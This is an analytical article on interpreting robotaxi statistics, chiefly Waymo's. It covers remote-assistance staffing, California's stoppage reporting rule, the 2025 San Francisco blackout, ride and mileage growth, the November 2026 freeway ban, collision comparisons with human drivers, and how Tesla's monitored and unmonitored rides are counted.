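Human Progress, a website that takes an optimistic view of technology, argues that having 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles shows that the system handles the vast majority of situations by itself, and that the cars cannot be remote-controlled. The second claim is sound. A remote driver would be busy for the whole ride, and 106 seconds is too short for a trip across town. Human Progress says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed about 1,000 people on duty.

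The first claim doesn't follow from staffing, because a useful piece of advice can be very short. If agents spent half their time on requests and each request took 30 seconds, they could handle about 1.8 requests per ride. The fleet drives about 10 miles per ride (4 million miles over 400,000 rides), so that would be one request every 5.7 miles. This is a rough ceiling on the request rate, and the true rate could be far lower. Brooks writes, without giving a source, that robotaxis are "believed" to need remote help every few miles. Waymo's staffing is consistent with that belief but isn't evidence for it.

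The figure of 43 vehicles per agent is based on the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or under repair, so the number of cars on the road per agent is lower.

Many people who keep the service running are not among the 70. The figure includes Waymo's Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and the police, but leaves out the rider support staff who speak to passengers when a trip is interrupted and the crews who retrieve stuck cars. It also leaves out mechanics, cleaners, charging staff and depot security. In its letter, Waymo describes its agents as "a relatively small portion" of the staff supporting the fleet. Brooks also mentions gig workers, who earn around $20 through an app called Honk for a small job such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Tow truck operators find stranded Waymos through the same app.

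Most of this work isn't supervision. A depot cleaner, for example, has no influence on how the car drives. Someone asking whether a particular ride was supervised can therefore ignore most of these workers. But anyone using ride counts to estimate how much labor a robotaxi saves has to include them, because a taxi driver would close the door and arrange a tow as part of the job.

### What California's stoppage rule records

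California comes closest to requiring companies to disclose remote help. Its Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, adopted a reporting rule in November 2024 after cars blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews. A stop is a reportable stoppage event if the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance and the stop lasts longer than a set time. Outside assistance includes remote guidance as well as someone coming to the car. The time is measured from when the car stops, even if it first stopped for an ordinary reason such as a red light, until it moves again.

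A stop of at least two minutes needs its own report covering the location, what the car was blocking (such as a travel lane or a crosswalk), whether a passenger was aboard and how the stop ended. Stops of at least 30 seconds go into monthly figures for the whole fleet.

| What happens | Individual report | Monthly fleet figures |
|---|---|---|
| An agent helps while the car is still moving | No | No |
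| The car stops, gets an answer and leaves after 20 seconds | No | No |
| The same, after 45 seconds | No | Yes |
| The same, after 150 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| The car waits ten minutes in a traffic jam and needs no help | No | No |

Since Waymo's agents usually reply within seconds, most of their help probably never produces an individual report. If agents replied faster, there would be fewer reports even if the cars requested help just as often. California's quarterly counts of assisted stops are therefore a lower bound on how often agents help.

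The monthly figures would fill some of the gap, but the public may not see them because Waymo maintains that its fleet-level stoppage data are confidential. For stops of 30 seconds or more, the California Public Utilities Commission requires the average and median length, the percentage that ended with someone removing the car, and the number of removals. It doesn't require the total number of stops, but anyone with access to the figures could calculate it. For example, if 20 removals made up 0.5% of stops, there were 4,000 stops.

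The rule was a compromise. San Francisco's transport agencies had suggested that reporting every call for remote assistance could be useful, even if many calls didn't indicate a problem. Waymo, Zoox and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, wanted to report only cars that someone had to retrieve in person. Waymo has since objected that, without an expert reviewing each stop, it can't always tell whether the car needed the help it got. If so, some reported stops overstate the cars' dependence on help. Data for the first quarter of 2025 need separate treatment because companies then had to report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car got outside help.

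### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The outage was an unplanned test of how much Waymo's fleet depended on people. Waymo (2026) described it in a filing to the commission the following month.

A Waymo treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases it first requests confirmation from a remote agent that it can go, and waits for the reply. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 PM the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and replies slowed down. Some cars sat at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or returning them to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

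Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, an average of 1.9 times per car. Waymo reports that over 96% of these stops ended with the vehicles "continuing on their way, driving fully autonomously", and that its staff or others retrieved the rest by hand. At most 63 stops therefore ended in a retrieval, and some of those cars were parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cases in which police, firefighters or other emergency staff had to move a car.

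The 96% describes how the stops ended, not the proportion of problems the cars solved alone. The commission defines a stoppage event as one in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, so the 96% includes a car that waited three minutes for an agent's "yes" and then drove off. Waymo also warns that the total includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other drivers, and it doesn't say how many involved a dark traffic light. We can't tell from the filing how many of the 1,593 cars would have started moving again without human help.

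An average like 43 vehicles per agent hides this sort of failure because many cars can need help at the same time. Suppose each of the 829 cars normally sends one question an hour, for a total of about 14 a minute. If a blackout makes each car send one every five minutes, the total rises to about 166 a minute. Seventy agents who take 30 seconds per answer can handle only 140 a minute, even if they ignore every other city. The rates are invented and the figure of 70 agents is from two months later, but the example shows how agents can become overloaded without any car becoming less capable.

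Brooks concludes that Waymo had too few people on duty, and regards the confirmation request as a leftover debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before running so many cars. Waymo explained in December that it had set up the checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It pointed out that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In both accounts, the cars could usually handle the intersections, but the service relied on people to answer quickly.

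By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden surges in such requests and a way to notify its cars of local power outages, so that they send fewer requests. This is a gain in autonomy only if the cars cross dark intersections as safely as before. Otherwise, Waymo has lowered its intervention rate by accepting more risk.

### Advice, or a person out of sight

Waymo says that its software drives at all times and that remote agents supply information the car can reject. The company has published a video in which a car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. It also hired the certification company TÜV SÜD, whose 2025 audit included several days at a remote assistance site and confirmed that the agents' work met an industry definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is better evidence of what agents are allowed to do than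 a company's word, but it didn't produce a public figure for how often they assist the cars.

Karpathy doubts that self-driving cars operate without people. In October 2025 he told Patel that "we haven't actually removed the person" and that companies have moved them to where passengers can't see them. But he said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system, and Waymo had not yet published its staffing figures. At 43 cars per agent, most of the drivers have gone, unless the rest of the support staff are counted as their replacements.

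Brooks makes the more careful case. Each January he scores the predictions he made in 2018, including one that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like one. But he uses the label "hemming and hawing" for achievements that appear to happen without human intervention while undisclosed people remain in the loop. He has an interest in using this label, because without it his prediction would look wrong. He also claims that a service relying on remote help falls short of Level 4, although SAE International's standard describes remote assistance as advice to a vehicle in driverless operation.

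Brooks's choice of measure, the human intervention rate, is harder to fault. He considers it the key metric for self-driving cars because it will determine whether they make money. It is also central to the dispute between Waymo and its critics. Waymo is talking about who controls the car at a given moment, while its critics are talking about whether the service could run without people. In the blackout, more than 96% of the stoppage events ended with the software driving the car away, but the service still had to shut down. How much this reliance on people matters in a normal week depends on the intervention rate, which Waymo says has fallen materially per mile but won't publish.

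### A rule for labeling a task

Two questions are enough to label a task, whether the machine is a taxi, a warehouse robot or a software agent:

1. Was a person watching this particular task, or required to approve its result before it took effect, with the means to stop it? If so, the task was **supervised**, even if the person did nothing.
2. If not, did any human act during the task change what the system did, including when it did it? If so, the task was **assisted**. If not, it was **unsupervised**.

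| Case | Label |
|---|---|
| A taxi ride with a safety monitor who never intervenes | Supervised |
| A remote worker drives a stuck car for 50 feet | Supervised for that stretch, so the ride is supervised in part |
| A car waits for an agent to confirm that it can cross a dark intersection | Assisted |
| The Waymo that passed the school bus in Austin | Assisted |
| A car asks a question but settles it before anyone answers | Unsupervised |
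| A manager reviews the recording of a finished ride | Unsupervised |
| A person must approve an agent's code before it goes live | Supervised |

An assisted task still belongs in unsupervised deployment volume, because nobody was monitoring it. An operator whose total includes both assisted and unassisted tasks should report the assisted share. If it won't, readers should treat that share as unknown, not zero. Judging by Waymo's letter and staffing, nobody was continuously watching the rides in its count, and the share that were assisted is unknown. If an operator won't say whether anyone was watching, its total can't be labeled as supervised or unsupervised.

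## How to read one company's robotaxi figures: Waymo

Waymo's rides count as unsupervised deployment volume, as far as its disclosures show, but changes in the number of rides are harder to interpret. Waymo announces round figures at irregular intervals. California's regulators also collect quarterly data, and federal recall filings give the size of the fleet. Together, these sources indicate that the service is still growing, though more slowly and less evenly than the announcements suggest.

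### Milestones and doubling times

Waymo was giving about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The table starts there and adds the figures the company has announced since. The doubling time assumes steady percentage growth between two dates:

doubling time = time elapsed × ln 2 / ln(later figure / earlier figure)

From August 2024 to April 2025, for example, it is 8 × 0.693 / ln(2.5), or about 6 months.

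| Period | Weekly rides at start | Weekly rides at end | Doubling time | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 months | 3,300 |
| May to August 2024 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 3 months | 16,700 |
| August 2024 to April 2025 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 6 months | 18,800 |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | 250,000 | 400,000 | 15 months | 15,000 |
| February to late March 2026 (7 weeks) | 400,000 | 500,000 | 5 months | 62,000 |

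The last row looks like a sudden acceleration, but rounding may account for most of it. Waymo's February figure, "more than 400,000", is a minimum. In its application to expand in California, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid trips a week across four states. If the true figure was already 450,000 in February, the doubling time over the next seven weeks was 46 weeks, compared with 22 weeks on the announced numbers. Combining the last two rows avoids this problem. Rides doubled in the 11 months between April 2025 and March 2026, so the doubling time rose from three months to six and then to eleven.

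The doubling time has probably lengthened again. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo was still describing its volume as more than half a million trips a week. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates from growth in Waymo's miles and vehicles that the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000. Counting from March, the doubling time would be about 16 months if the number is 700,000 and nearly five years if it is 550,000.

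The number of weekly rides added each month has been much steadier, at between 15,000 and 19,000 from May 2024 onward, leaving aside the seven weeks in early 2026. Constant additions lengthen the doubling time, because 17,000 rides are a third of 50,000 but only 3% of 500,000. Forecasts that assume constant percentage growth therefore soon come out too high. eWeek extrapolated the growth from 10,000 to 250,000 weekly rides and projected a million by early 2026, when the announced figure was 400,000.

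A second series is miles driven, which Waymo updates every quarter. The first figure comes from The Verge Today, the second from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and the last two from Waymo's own safety pages.

| Through | Total driverless miles | Average per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 22.2 million | |
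| September 2025 | 127 million | 7.0 million |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 15.6 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 16.9 million |

The 2026 totals cover five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo was operating in other cities by then, so part of the slowdown may be due to growth that these totals leave out.

The same limit affects FutureSearch's estimate that weekly miles rose by about half, from 3.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 to 6 million in late November. The second-quarter figure matches the five-area total (50.7 million miles ÷ 13 weeks). If the November figure covers every city, some of the apparent growth comes from comparing five areas with the whole network.

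### What California's filings add

Companies that run robotaxis in California must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission within about a month of each quarter's end. Hubbard takes the third-quarter figures from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that compiles the commission's spreadsheets. Rides fell 3% to 4.08 million over the quarter, but September was Waymo's busiest month on record in the state, with 1,528,823 rides.

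| 2026 | California rides per week |
|---|---|
| April, the previous peak | 330,400 |
| June | 315,000 |
| July and August | 288,000 |
| September | 357,000 |

Weak figures in July and August lowered the quarter's result, but September more than made up for them. September's figure was 50% higher than in September 2025 but only 8% higher than in April.

The filings also include the number of requested trips, which the milestones omit. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data* lists 3.9 million requests in the last quarter of 2025, of which Waymo fulfilled 95.5%, leaving about 175,000 that didn't become rides. A rise in that number would be an early sign of trouble that a count of completed rides would miss. However, it doesn't measure how often the driving system fails, since a customer may have canceled or Waymo may have had no car nearby.

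All of these figures are Waymo's own count. The CPUC's data page, *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, shows that the company corrected several 2022 reports that had left out trips by guests of its employees. Waymo has also withheld parts of every quarterly report since it began carrying passengers under its current type of permit in 2022. In August 2026, the commission still listed all of those confidentiality claims as under review.

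Waymo's safety pages allow a rough check on the compiled figures. Subtracting the March totals for the Bay Area and Los Angeles from the June totals gives 30.6 million driverless miles in the second quarter. Hubbard's figures imply 28.2 million for California (33.3 million ÷ 1.18). The 8% gap could arise if the safety pages include driving outside passenger service. The two results are close enough to rule out a gross error in the compilation, but not a mistake in Waymo's own records, since both sources depend on those records.

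Hubbard gives no minimum length for the 161,824 assistance stops. They probably come from the reports that the California Public Utilities Commission requires for each stop of two minutes or more, because those reports record whether the car resumed after remote guidance. If so, the count leaves out shorter stops. It includes stops by empty cars, since the commission treats a car as in service while it waits for a customer or drives to a pickup.

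### Empty miles

Every taxi drives some distance without a passenger, to reach the next customer or to wait somewhere busier. Empty miles fell from 51.5% of Waymo's driving in California in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025, according to The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*. The share was 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose to 47.9% in the third.

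Almost all the growth in mileage that quarter was empty:

Second quarter: 28.2 million miles × 41.1% ≈ 11.6 million empty
Third quarter: 33.3 million miles × 47.9% ≈ 16.0 million empty

Empty driving accounted for 4.4 million of the 5.1 million added miles. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half.

Hubbard offers three explanations, which could all be true. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare for new territory, or positioned its fleet less efficiently while its freeway service was returning. The data don't distinguish between them.

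Empty miles should count in measures of safety or driving skill, because the car still drives with nobody at the wheel and encounters the same pedestrians and road works. But an empty mile does not complete a task for a customer, so total mileage exaggerates growth in the work that Waymo's cars do.

### Remote help per mile and per ride

Empty miles also determine whether Waymo's dependence on remote help looks stable or worse. Hubbard gives assistance stops per 1,000 miles as 4.9 in both quarters. The second-quarter rate per ride has to be worked out from the published changes:

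Rides: 4.08 million ÷ 0.97 ≈ 4.21 million
Miles: 33.3 million ÷ 1.18 ≈ 28.2 million
Stops: 28.2 million × 4.9 / 1,000 ≈ 138,000
Stops per 100 rides: 138,000 ÷ 4.21 million × 100 ≈ 3.3

| Assistance stops in California | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 | None |
| Per 1,000 miles with a passenger aboard | 8.4 | 9.3 | Up 12% |
| Per 100 rides | 3.3 | 4.0 | Up 21% |
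| Total | 138,000 | 161,824 | Up 17% |

The rates per mile and per ride differ because Waymo drove farther for each ride:

stops per ride = stops per mile × miles per ride

Miles per ride went from 6.7 to 8.2. Part of that increase came from customers taking longer trips, which averaged 4.25 miles, up from 3.93. Dividing the trip length by the share of miles with a passenger aboard gives the full distance:

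Second quarter: 3.93 ÷ 0.589 ≈ 6.7 miles per ride
Third quarter: 4.25 ÷ 0.521 ≈ 8.2 miles per ride

Longer trips alone would have raised stops per ride by 8%, and the larger share of empty driving alone by 13%. Together they account for the whole increase, so there is no evidence here that the cars got stuck more easily.

The rate per mile is the best of the four for judging how well the software drives without help, because a car can get stuck with or without a passenger. The rate per ride is better for estimating labor costs, since fares also have to cover the help that empty cars receive. The total is more useful to a city worried about blocked lanes, because a stopped car is in the way however many successful rides the fleet gave.

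Even the assistance rate per mile is an imperfect guide to skill, because the mix of miles changed. Freeway driving began to return during the quarter, and freeways present different problems from downtown streets. Waymo can also change how readily its cars seek help. After its cars entered freeway work zones in the spring, Waymo made changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when this happens, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). More help of that kind would raise the assistance rate and might make the service safer. A flat rate over two quarters therefore doesn't show that the software stayed the same.

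### More cars, or busier cars

Weekly rides equal the number of vehicles multiplied by the rides each one gives per week. Waymo rarely announces its fleet size, but it issues recalls for its own software and must state how many vehicles each recall covers. *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (FOX Business) gives 3,791 vehicles for a recall in May 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for November.

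| Date | Vehicles | Weekly rides | Rides per vehicle per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and September 2024 | About 600 | 100,000 | 24 |
| February 2026 | 3,000 | 400,000 | 19 |
| March to May 2026 | 3,791 | 500,000 | 19 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | More than 500,000 | More than 16 |

The 2024 fleet figure counts roughly 300 Waymo cars in San Francisco and 300 in Phoenix. It leaves out Los Angeles, so the rate of 24 rides per car per day is somewhat too high. The later rates are somewhat too low because the ride counts after 2024 are minimums.

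Between 2024 and the spring of 2026, Waymo's rides grew fivefold and its fleet about sixfold. The growth came from putting more cars on the road, and each car was probably no busier than before. To match February's rate per vehicle, the November fleet would have to give about 600,000 rides a week (4,488 × 400,000 ÷ 3,000). That is possible, but Waymo hasn't announced such a figure.

This makes ride growth weaker evidence of technical progress than it first appears. Buying thousands of cars shows confidence in the software, but it also depends on how much money the company can raise and how fast a factory can deliver. Rides could double between two dates without any improvement in the software if the company bought twice as many cars and found riders for them.

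Recall counts include cars that are charging or under repair, and each recall covers only vehicles with the relevant defect. The June filing listed only the 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways without a driver. FutureSearch compares that number with November's 4,488 and calculates that the fleet grew by roughly 16%. If Waymo also had cars in June that couldn't use freeways, the true growth was smaller.

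Service area is a poor substitute for either number. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a breakdown by city from September 2026. Phoenix had the largest service area, at 350 square miles, but just over 500 cars. Los Angeles had more than 900 cars in about 120 square miles, about five times as many per square mile as Phoenix. Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio each had only dozens of cars, so opening in a new city adds very little to the ride count at first.

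Even the number of cities depends on how one counts them. On November 17, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gave 15 cities, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas. Herger's list has 14 rows and would have 15 if it listed San José separately from San Francisco.

### How much of the service is in California

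Waymo gave 315,000 paid trips a week in California in June 2026, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. That is 63% of a national total of 500,000. September's 357,000 would be 71% of the same total. Both percentages are upper limits because the national figure is a minimum. If Waymo was giving 600,000 rides a week nationally by September, California's share was 60%, and at 700,000 it was 51%.

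Waymo's mileage is also concentrated in California. Its five main areas added 50.7 million miles in the second quarter, of which 30.6 million, or 60%, were in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Including the newer cities would lower that share somewhat. California probably accounts for between half and two-thirds of Waymo's rides.

Mixing up the state and the city can produce a large error. Herger attributes 1.4 million monthly rides to the San Francisco area alone, notes that the area has just under a third of the fleet, and estimates about 4 million rides a month nationally. But 1.4 million is close to Road to Autonomy's figure for the whole of California. The state had at least 2,100 of about 3,800 cars, so the same method gives

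315,000 rides a week × 3,800 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 570,000 rides a week

or about 2.5 million a month. This assumes that cars elsewhere are as busy as those in California, which may be generous for cities that have only just opened.

The fleet count also helps show how often each car gets remote help. California's 161,824 assistance stops over 92 days come to about 1,760 a day. With at least 2,100 cars, that is an average of less than one a day per car, not counting any help too brief to appear in the data.

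Because so much of Waymo's volume is in California, a decision by one state agency or a wet week in San Francisco can change its national ride count more than successful launches in several new cities.

### Storms, demand and the summer pause

Some changes in the ride count have little to do with how well the cars drive. Protests in Los Angeles reduced ridership in the summer of 2025, which makes growth from that summer to the summer of 2026 look larger. Waymo suspended Bay Area service because of storms on November 23, 2026, and began gradually restarting it two days later, according to FutureSearch.

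A change in fare rules can also create a break in the series. Waymo began carrying passengers in a new vehicle, the Ojai, in June 2026, but California didn't yet allow it to charge them (Ars Technica, *Free Waymo rides in California?*, 2026). A series limited to paid rides would omit those trips, then jump once Waymo could collect fares, even if the same cars carried the same people. In August, the commission ruled on Waymo's requests to use the vehicle and to expand its territory (CPUC, 2026). That was just before the record month, but the number of free trips isn't public.

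Bad weather can reveal limits in the cars' driving ability. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because a car on a higher-speed road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that the company also paused service in several Southern states to improve the software. The cars were no less capable than before the storms, which exposed a limit that hadn't shown in dry weeks.

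The freeway pause that began in May can't by itself explain the dip in July and August, though Hubbard links the two. Without freeways, long trips take more time and some customers choose another way to travel, which can explain why rides were lower in June than in April. But the pause already covered all of June, when Waymo gave 315,000 California rides a week. Rides fell another 9% in July and August, even though freeway service began to return at the end of July. Summer demand or some other cause probably contributed.

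Even the date Waymo returned to freeways is unclear. Waymo said in its recall filing that it "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25, but Hubbard and Popa both put the return a month later. Waymo may have meant cars without paying passengers, but it didn't specify. Anyone using the pause to explain a change in rides needs the date when customers could take freeway trips again.

### The November freeway ban

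The events behind the two freeway stoppages form one sequence, which is mostly in NHTSA's June recall filing and Popa's report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| April 11 and 19, 2026 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter Bay Area freeway lanes with active construction |
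| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software on 3,871 vehicles |
| Late July | Freeway rides return |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| November 11 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bans Waymo from the state's freeways |
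| By November 17 | Waymo stops freeway driving in every market |
| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls |

The DMV called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had repeatedly entered work zones despite the restriction and repairs that followed the May incidents. The ban covers tests as well as rides, and the DMV won't lift it until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service.

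Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the two recalls. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6.

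Unlike a storm or a slow summer, these incidents are evidence about what the cars can do, but they don't show that the cars had become worse. More likely, the software had a weakness from the start, the June update fixed only part of it, and the cars then met a work zone that the update didn't handle. The problem with school buses was similar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo installed it.

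The filing and the DMV describe 16 entries into work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, which is very few for a service that drives about 17 million miles a month in its main markets. But a low average doesn't mean that road workers at a particular site are safe, and these failures came in groups: five in one day, then seven, then three. Every car runs much the same software, so a closure that one car mishandles can cause the next to fail too. A long record without failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the rule of three implies, because ten thousand trips past the same easy junction test the software less than ten thousand trips in different conditions.

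The ride count did not predict the freeway ban, which came six weeks after the end of a record September. The headline figure did not reflect the ban afterward either, because Waymo could still report more than half a million weekly trips on surface streets. Aguilar Prieto notes that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas, so the ban did not affect most of its markets. Any effect on California rides should appear in the fourth-quarter filing, due on February 1, 2027. Even if those rides do not fall, the loss of freeways matters for the cars' autonomy because it shrinks their operating domain.

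### Collisions and the comparison with human drivers

Collision totals, like remote help figures, need a denominator. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but that the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. The rate is the right measure of how safely a car drives, though the total matters to a city's emergency services.

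Statewide, Waymo's collision rate was clearly lower in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Waymo drove 18% more miles, so at the second quarter's rate it would have had about 343 collisions (291 × 1.18). It reported 201. Chance could explain a difference of a few dozen, but hardly one of 142. Collisions per 100,000 rides also fell, from 6.9 to 4.9, so the extra empty miles don't explain the improvement. California counts any contact as a collision, however slight. Across Waymo's markets, 41% of the crashes it reports to NHTSA changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than one mile an hour.

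To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo starts from police-reported crash rates in the counties where it operates. It adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, then estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. For example, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a 94.8% reduction, which implies 58 expected and 3 observed.

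| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes between vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. The advantage is smaller for rear-end collisions, of which Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

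The 95% reduction is imprecise because it rests on only three serious crashes. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. One or two misclassified crashes would also change the estimate noticeably. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it can't get the report in time.

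Most of the room for disagreement is in the human benchmark. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo publishes its crash and mileage data for others to check, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Readers can use the published numbers to test several of the choices in that method.

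San Francisco strongly affects the result because its human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix. The city and its surroundings account for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes (82.4 × 6.71 ≈ 553 of 1,024). Without the San Francisco area, Waymo's reduction would be 73%, which is still large and is a better guide to what a city with safer streets might gain.

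Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that 32% are not reported to police. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't make the same correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes its advantage over human drivers look smaller than it is.

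The benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. That makes it the right comparison for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace average driving, but too easy a standard for deciding whether a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive taxi driver. Waymo acknowledges the difference, but explains that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because there are no reliable public figures for how many miles they drive.

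Waymo's comparison with human drivers also can't adjust for time of day, because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo if its cars do more of their driving then than ordinary motorists do, and too favorable if they do less.

The human benchmark excludes freeways, which is the omission most relevant to November's events. People generally have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so any freeway driving in Waymo's 271.3 million miles would make its reduction look larger than it is. The results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars, with the remote help they receive, injure fewer people on surface streets than average drivers do. But they can't be used to assess the DMV's objection, which concerns construction crews on freeways.

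## How to compare robotaxi and truck operators that count differently

Comparing operators' mileage can mislead when the figures cover different periods. In October 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said of the race with Waymo in Austin, "It was never a real contest." *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) traces the remark to a chart of driverless miles. Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor aboard in the week to October 18. Waymo's figure was 406,000 miles a week, but that was its average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. If Waymo's Austin driving has grown by 8% since then, Tesla's lead disappears. Tesla's own total had risen 30% in a week, from about 337,000. Across all markets, Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the spring, seven times Tesla's best week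 of 558,000.

At least both companies were counting miles with no monitor aboard. Many comparisons lack even that much common ground.

### Five questions for each figure

Before comparing two operators, answer these questions for both:

1. What is the unit (a ride, a mile, a vehicle or a city), and what period does it cover?
2. Who was in the vehicle, or following it?
3. Did the public pay?
4. What was the operating domain?
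5. Who produced the number?

The unit alone can change a figure severalfold. One quarter of Waymo's driving in California gives four different totals.

| Unit | Waymo in California, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million |
| Miles driven with a passenger aboard | 17.3 million |
| Passenger-miles | About 24 million |

Passenger-miles are distance multiplied by the number of people in the car. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* uses this unit, so three people sharing a five-mile ride add 15 miles to its total. The estimate in the table assumes 1.4 passengers per ride. According to a comment on the DSHR's Blog post *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), that average comes from a study by Awad Abdelhalim of MIT, which found that Waymo carried 19.3 million passengers on 13.8 million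 trips.

A reader can sometimes convert one unit into another. Waymo's cars drove between 6.7 and 8.2 miles per ride in California in the middle of 2026, including empty miles. If Tesla's cars drive a similar distance per ride, 558,000 miles a week is 68,000 to 83,000 rides, compared with Waymo's half a million a week. But no conversion factor can show how many of a car's monitored miles it could have driven unmonitored.

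Payment matters because a fare shows that someone outside the company wanted the trip, and because a total of paid miles normally leaves out the drive to the pickup.

### Who was in Tesla's cars

Tesla launched its Austin service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a safety monitor in each front passenger seat. Its ride-hailing cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had a driver behind the wheel (Levin, 2026, *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years*).

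Tesla began public robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in the car on January 22, 2026. Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, who said that only "a few" cars in the fleet would run this way at first. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* adds that videos showed other Teslas, with monitors inside, following these cars closely. If those monitors could stop the car ahead, the rides were still supervised.

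When only some cars in a fleet run without a safety monitor, an announcement of unsupervised rides can be true but apply to very few rides. At the time, a volunteer's tracking project had found 32 cars in Austin. If three of them had no monitor and the app assigned cars at random, a rider would need about 11 trips on average to get one of those three (32 ÷ 3), and about one rider in seven would still not have had one after 20 trips ((29/32)²⁰ ≈ 14%).

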